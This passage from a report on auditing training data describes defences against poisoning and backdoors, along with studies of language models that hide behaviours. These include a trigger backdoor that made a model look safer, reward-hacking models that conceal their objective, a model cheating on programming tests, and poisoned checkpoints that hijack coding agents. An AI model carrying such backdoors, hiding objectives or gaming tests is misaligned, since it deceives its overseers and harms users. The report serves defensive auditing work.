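Madl also built a harmless stand-in for a backdoor, in which a secret trigger made the model comply with requests marked "restricted". Another form of active probing searched for a prompt that would make the model comply without the trigger. In the test on a Gemma model, the backdoored student complied less readily than clean students (31% compared with 78%), so it would have looked safer than they did.

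The training prompts in these experiments still contained factual claims or access requests, so the data had some connection to the behaviour. The sycophancy tests used only about 20 facts and models with up to 4 billion parameters. These results show that the audits can fail, but not how often they would fail on ordinary training data.

### Finding a trait that nobody has named

If the suspect teacher has produced data for several tasks, the auditor can look for what those datasets have in common. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, published a method for this in October 2026, called STIFLE:

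1. Fine-tune a separate copy of the same base model on each dataset.
2. Record each update Δⱼ, the change in the copy's weights, and calculate the average update Δ̄.
3. Measure how the updates vary around that average, which gives a matrix S.
4. Calculate S⁻¹Δ̄, which favours directions that are consistent across the datasets.

The method assumes that the teacher's trait affects every update about equally, while useful skills vary with the task. Suppose the trait's strength in four updates is 0.9, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.1, and a skill's strength is 1, 9, 1 and 9. The skill has a larger average (5 compared with 1) but also a much larger variance (16 compared with 0.01). Dividing each average by its variance gives 100 for the trait and about 0.3 for the skill. Egan and colleagues proved that the result points close to the trait if the trait is much more consistent than any skill and does not vary with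 the skills.

The auditor can learn what the direction means by amplifying it in the model and reading the answers. Egan and colleagues used data from ten tasks, including number lists, code, colour names and news summaries, all generated by teacher models with a favourite animal. When the direction was strongly amplified, the model mentioned the animal even when asked about something unrelated, such as the capital of France. Removing the right amount of the direction suppressed the preference with little effect on the task.

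The method always returns a direction, even if there is no trait to find, so Egan and colleagues describe it as a way to produce something to inspect. Their experiments used only one model. Each teacher had the same instruction in every task, which fits the method's assumption that a trait is consistent across tasks. A backdoor that matters in only one task might violate that assumption.

### Blind tests and false alarm rates

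Many of these audit methods have no blind test, in which the user does not know the trait beforehand, and few come with a false alarm rate.

| Method | Does the user need to know the trait? | Tested blind? | Stated false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder features | No | Partly: the Tulu-3 phrase was a new discovery | None |
| Data gradients | Yes, to choose a direction | No | None |
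| Predicting behaviour from data | Yes, to choose the questions | No | None |
| Activation comparison | No | Yes, with an AI agent | None: all 33 models had narrow training |
| Coverage | No, but needs the teacher's parameters | Yes, with results predicted in advance | 20% with no misses, in the digit setting |
| Token scan | No | Yes, automatically | 6.7%, for single-token traits |
| STIFLE | No | No: researchers counted mentions of a known animal | None |

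In the best-known blind test with people, held in 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit flaws in how its answers would be scored and to conceal this objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what it was hiding, and three of them found out, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The test shows that people can uncover an unknown objective, but it can't be used to estimate a false alarm rate because its only model had a real flaw. Researchers later gave the task to AI agents, and Madl puts their success at about 13% for a single agent and 42% when researchers combined the work of several.

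*AuditBench* makes this kind of test repeatable. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations or secretly favouring Russia's interests. An AI agent without access to the training data investigated each model using different tools. It identified the hidden behaviour 35.5% of the time through conversation alone, and 58.0% of the time with the best tool, which had another model write varied openings for the suspect model to continue.

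Sparse autoencoders helped little overall, though they made a difference in some cases. With one set of models that were sceptical of AI regulation, the autoencoders raised the agent's success from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16. In another case, the model cheated on programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. The autoencoder showed features about the format of programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. People also missed a flaw when they looked at heat maps that contained evidence of it. Sheshadri and colleagues expect more capable agents to make better use of the tools.

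Every model in *AuditBench* had a hidden behaviour, and the agent always made ten guesses, any one of which could count as a success. It would also make ten guesses about a clean model, so an auditor relying on it would need to test clean models too.

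## Planning an audit and stating what its report can claim

Each method described so far detects some attacks and misses others, often with no sign that it has missed anything. An auditor therefore needs to use several methods and record which attacks none of them could have found.

### The order of work

A workable audit has six steps:

1. Record where each part of the dataset came from, who labeled it, and which model produced any machine-generated text or pictures.
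2. Name the attacks in scope and the smallest number of poisons the audit should find.
3. Choose detectors whose assumptions differ.
4. Group the examples they flag by what they share, such as a label, a source or similar activations.
5. Train models without the flagged examples and compare them with models trained on everything.
6. Write down what nobody tested.

An audit starts with the origin of the data because it affects the later steps. If most of the flagged pictures come from one website, the auditor knows where to look next. If a trusted earlier version of the dataset exists, the auditor can use Esfandiari and colleagues' comparison test. The auditor has to choose which attacks to look for before choosing detectors, because different attacks can affect the same signal in opposite ways. Unusually low training loss can point to a backdoor with a simple trigger, while high loss can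 point to wrong labels.

Suppose two detectors each miss 30% of poisons and flag 1% of clean images. If their errors are independent, flagging every image that either detector flags reduces the miss rate to 9% (0.3 × 0.3) and raises the false alarm rate to about 2%. If they miss the same poisons, the miss rate stays at 30%. Spectral signatures and activation clustering both rely on unusual activations, and NIST reports that both were ineffective against clean-label backdoors in malware classifiers, so running them together would have helped little.

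The table pairs checks that rely on different assumptions.

| Attack in scope | One check | A check with a different assumption | What to compare after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | People compare pictures with labels | A trusted classifier looks for disagreements with the labels | Accuracy in each class |
| Availability poison | A simple network fits the data suspiciously well | Heavy compression raises accuracy on trusted pictures | Accuracy on pictures from another source |
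| Backdoor | Feature strength ranks the training pictures | Trigger reconstruction examines the trained model | How often a reconstructed trigger works |
| Targeted poison | Meta-Sift selects a small clean set for other detectors to use | The comparison test uses an earlier clean version | Answers to the inputs that matter most |

Comparing overall accuracy is a poor way to detect poisoning. In *Poisoned Acoustics*, Dahme (2025) relabeled 48 recordings of trucks as cars in the training set of a network that identifies vehicles by sound. Those recordings were 0.5% of the dataset but about a quarter of the trucks in the training set. The network then classified 95.7% of trucks as cars, yet overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. Trucks made up only 2.7% of the recordings, so if the test set has the same mix, getting every truck wrong can lower overall accuracy by at most 2.7 points. Measuring accuracy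 for each class would have exposed the attack.

### A hundred poisons in a million images

Khaddaj and colleagues cite backdoor attacks on web-scale datasets that needed only about 100 poisons. In a hypothetical dataset of a million images with 100 feature-only poisons, a detector with a 5% miss rate and a 1% false alarm rate would flag 95 of the poisons and 9,999 clean images. Fewer than 1% of the flagged images would be poisons.

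The developer might ask people to review the 10,094 flagged images and delete the ones that look suspicious. At the pace of Liu and colleagues' participants, this would take one person about nine hours. But if the reviewers miss 86% of feature-only poisons, as Zeng and colleagues' labellers did, they will delete only about 13 of the 95 and return the other 82 to the dataset. With the five that the detector missed, 87 of the 100 poisons remain. The miss rate of the whole procedure is

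1 − 0.95 × 0.14 ≈ 0.87

This is slightly worse than if the same people had viewed all one million images. The detector saved them a great deal of time, but they then dismissed nearly all of the altered images it had correctly flagged.

Deleting every flagged image without looking at it would leave five poisons and remove 1% of the clean data. Many developers could accept that loss, but it could include most of the examples of a rare dog breed. Real detectors can also flag far more than 1%. Khaddaj and colleagues usually removed 10% of the dataset, which here would be 100,000 images. Five poisons can also be enough for some attacks. In Lukas and Kerschbaum's CIFAR-10 tests, five mislabeled pictures with a patch often planted a working backdoor.

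### Deciding by retraining

A developer who wants to keep the harmless images among those flagged needs to know which ones change what a model learns. Retraining tests this directly, so the developer should rely on it rather than on a reviewer's opinion that an image looks normal.

NIST describes an early method called RONI, which tests training examples one at a time and excludes any that lower the model's accuracy when added. That makes sense for availability attacks. However, a single feature-only poison hardly affects accuracy, and attackers design backdoors not to lower it. The auditor therefore has to test groups of images and measure more than accuracy.

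Removing one group at a time can fail too. If the 95 flagged poisons are spread evenly over ten groups, removing any one group leaves about 90 of the original 100 in the dataset, and the backdoor probably still works. It is safer to begin by removing everything:

1. Train several models on the full dataset and several without any of the flagged images.
2. Compare them on the measures chosen for each attack.
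3. If they differ, add the groups back one at a time to see which ones restore the suspicious behaviour.
4. Delete those groups and search the rest of the dataset for similar images.

Models differ a little from one training run to the next, and deleting any 10,000 images may change them a little more. The auditor therefore needs a control, such as 19 models, each trained without a random set of images that matches the flagged set in size and mix of classes. If the flagged images have no more effect than random ones, there is a one in 20 chance that the model trained without them will differ more from the original than all 19 controls do. An auditor who tests 20 harmless groups should expect one false alarm on average, so any group that stands out is worth testing again with new training runs.

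Forty full training runs on CIFAR-10 would take about 60 hours at the speed of Zeng and colleagues' runs. Training a large language model 40 times would be infeasible. An auditor can use a smaller model instead, but it may not show the same effect. For example, Hu and colleagues' file-path trigger worked far less often on their smallest model than on their largest.

A retraining test also detects only the effects that the auditor measures. If the poisons make a model misclassify one particular photograph, and the auditor doesn't have that photograph, the models trained with and without the flagged images may look identical. The auditor can then report that the flagged images had no measured effect, but not that they are clean. A measured effect doesn't prove an attack either, since removing every picture of a tennis ball would also change the model.

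### Measuring the audit's own miss rate

An auditor can estimate the miss rate of the whole procedure by planting harmless test patterns in a copy of the dataset. In a similar research experiment, Khaddaj and colleagues added a small red square to a random 1% of the CIFAR-10 training pictures and changed their labels to one class. Because they knew which 500 pictures they had altered, they could measure how a model's response grew with the number of altered pictures it had trained on.

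One person plants the patterns in a copy of the dataset and keeps the list secret. The patterns should cover each attack in scope, in numbers close to the smallest the audit should find. This person also trains a model on the copy to confirm that the patterns work, for example that a planted square changes the model's answer. If they don't work, the test only measures how well the audit finds harmless changes. The others then carry out every step of the audit, including any human review, and count what they found. They should run the same steps on trusted data with nothing planted to estimate the false alarm rate.

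If the audit finds 95 of 100 planted images, the estimated miss rate is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 11%. That calculation treats the images as independent, but a hundred copies of the same red square are closer to one test than to a hundred, because a detector that finds one copy will probably find most of them. Planting many different patterns is more informative. Even then, an audit that finds all of 20 patterns could have a true miss rate of up to 14% for patterns of that kind, at the same confidence level.

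Auditors should keep the planted patterns out of the real dataset. Someone might forget to remove them, and a strong planted trigger could hide a weaker real one from any method that looks for the strongest feature.

Testing detectors on planted attacks reveals little about how they will handle other kinds of attack. In Zeng and colleagues' comparison, ranking by self-influence kept out every poison from Turner and colleagues' backdoor but did worse than random selection on wrong labels. An auditor who had planted only the backdoor would have thought the method perfect. A new type of attack may differ from the planted ones in the property that the detectors rely on, and planting more familiar patterns won't reveal this.

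### Provenance records and hashes

Some controls work without anyone reading the data. The simplest uses a cryptographic hash, a short value that is calculated from a file and changes if the file does. Some dataset publishers distribute a list of web addresses instead of the pictures. NIST warns that attackers may be able to buy some of the expired domains on such a list and put their own content there. If the publisher also releases a hash for each file, the downloader can reject any file whose hash doesn't match.

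Dahme proposes protecting the labels in the same way. His system calculates a hash for each recording from its identifier, its label and the hashes of its files. It then combines the hashes in pairs, repeating this until a single root hash remains, which forms a structure called a Merkle tree. Changing one label changes the root, and checking one example out of a million takes about 20 further hashes, because 2²⁰ is about a million. The dataset's publisher signs the root with a secret key, and the training program stops if the data do not match the signed root.

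Dahme calls controls of this kind the only reliable defences against the two attacks he tested, label changes and a patch. They are reliable only against changes made after someone calculates the hashes. If an artist alters a picture before posting it, or an attacker publishes a poisoned document before anyone collects it, the hash will match the altered version. A matching hash shows that the data have not changed since it was calculated, so it is most useful when someone had good reason to trust the data at that point.

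Records of origin have become more important as developers build on datasets and models made by others. In *Trained to betray* (November 2026), Microsoft security researchers Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues describe how attackers can hijack coding agents through the materials used in post-training (any training after pretraining). Attackers can poison a dataset or a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of a model's parameters. Either can lead to remote code execution, in which the attacker runs programs on someone else's computer. A developer could therefore audit a dataset thoroughly and still end up with a backdoored agent because the starting checkpoint was poisoned.

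Ordinary tests may not reveal such a backdoor, and safety training may not remove it. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) notes that a range of safety training methods failed to remove backdoors in Anthropic's experiments. The developer's records should therefore cover models as well as data, and give the supplier, version, date and hash of each. For machine-generated data, they should also name the model that wrote it, because subliminal signals pass most easily between models that share starting weights. If an agent collected the data while browsing, the records should list the sites it visited, since instructions hidden in a web page can corrupt what the agent does there.

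Good records also help after an attack. If a supplier's dataset turns out to be poisoned, the developer can identify every model trained on it. NIST describes a technique called poison forensics, which traces an attack on a deployed model back to the training examples responsible. This works only if the developer has kept the exact training data.

### Training with a guarantee

Training many models on separate parts of the data and taking a majority vote also requires no inspection. NIST lists Deep Partition Aggregation as one such method. Suppose a developer divides the million images into 1,000 parts by a fixed rule and trains one model on each. Of these models, 620 classify a new photograph as "hen" and 380 as "ostrich". Each poisoned image is in only one part, so it can change at most one vote. Even if an attacker changes 119 votes, "hen" still wins 501 to 499. The 100 poisons in the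 hypothetical dataset therefore cannot change this answer, wherever they are and whatever they look like.

The guarantee applies to each answer separately. If the vote were 560 to 440, the guarantee would cover only 59 poisons, and 100 could reverse the result. Using fewer, larger parts makes the models more accurate but leaves fewer votes, so the guarantee can cover fewer poisons. An attacker who controls 1% of the dataset has 10,000 poisons, far more than a vote among 1,000 models can withstand.

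Differential privacy limits how much any one training example can influence the model, usually by adding noise during training. It was designed to protect personal data, but it also limits the influence of each poisoned example. NIST cautions that it may reduce accuracy.

### Wording the findings

An audit report cannot truthfully state that a dataset contains no poisons. In the hypothetical case, it could identify the dataset by its root hash and state that the auditors looked for wrong labels, class-wide patterns, and backdoors with at least 100 poisons. It could add that the procedure found 18 of 20 planted patterns of these kinds. It could also state that the auditors deleted two groups of images after retraining tests, and name the model they used for those tests. It should list what the auditors did not test, such as attacks on single inputs, backdoors with fewer than 100 poisons, and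 effects on other types of model.

This list may describe most of the remaining risk. Suppose that, before the audit, the dataset has a 5% chance of containing an attack in scope and a 5% chance of containing one out of scope. If the audit misses 10% of attacks in scope, cannot detect the others, and finds nothing, the first probability falls to about 0.5% and the second stays at about 5%.

The report should also carry a date, because a system may learn from new data after the audit. NIST's examples of real poisoning attacks include attacks on Gmail's spam filter, the malware-scanning service VirusTotal, and Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which users corrupted within 24 hours in 2016. All three attacks relied on the system continuing to learn from new data after its release, which an audit of the original training set would not have covered.

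### What the EU AI Act and NIST ask for

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" AI systems. Such systems include those for certain listed uses, such as some forms of biometric identification, and those that form part of products covered by EU safety law. Under Article 10, as amended in July 2026, developers must use training, validation and testing datasets that meet the Act's quality criteria, some of which concern detecting and correcting bias.

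Article 15 explicitly covers poisoning. In the wording reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, developers must take measures, "where appropriate", to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" attacks on training data, pretrained components and inputs. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 15*, the article also requires the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks for accuracy and robustness. It does not set a maximum miss rate or prescribe a detector. An audit report can therefore serve as evidence that a developer took measures against poisoning, but there is no official score for it to meet.

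Neither article applies yet. Both were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the amending regulation postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The European Union attributed the postponement to delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. Systems already on the market by the relevant date generally do not have to comply until their design changes significantly.

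The amendment also gives some developers another way to meet Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. Regulators will treat a high-risk system as meeting them if it falls under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act and satisfies certain conditions in that law. An auditor should check which law the developer is relying on. General-purpose models have separate cybersecurity rules in Article 55. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal difficulties and shortcomings in both articles.

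NIST's March 2025 report on adversarial machine learning is voluntary guidance, so it has no date of application and no one can formally fail it. For targeted poisoning, which NIST calls notoriously hard to defend against, it suggests restricting access to training data, cleaning and validating the data, and keeping records that confirm their origin and integrity. For data collected from the web, NIST recommends checking downloads against published hashes, and warns that finding poisons in a large body of training data may be very difficult. NIST also suggests treating a model as an untrusted part of a larger system. For example, a developer could limit which commands a coding agent can run, so that a backdoor the audit missed can do less damage.
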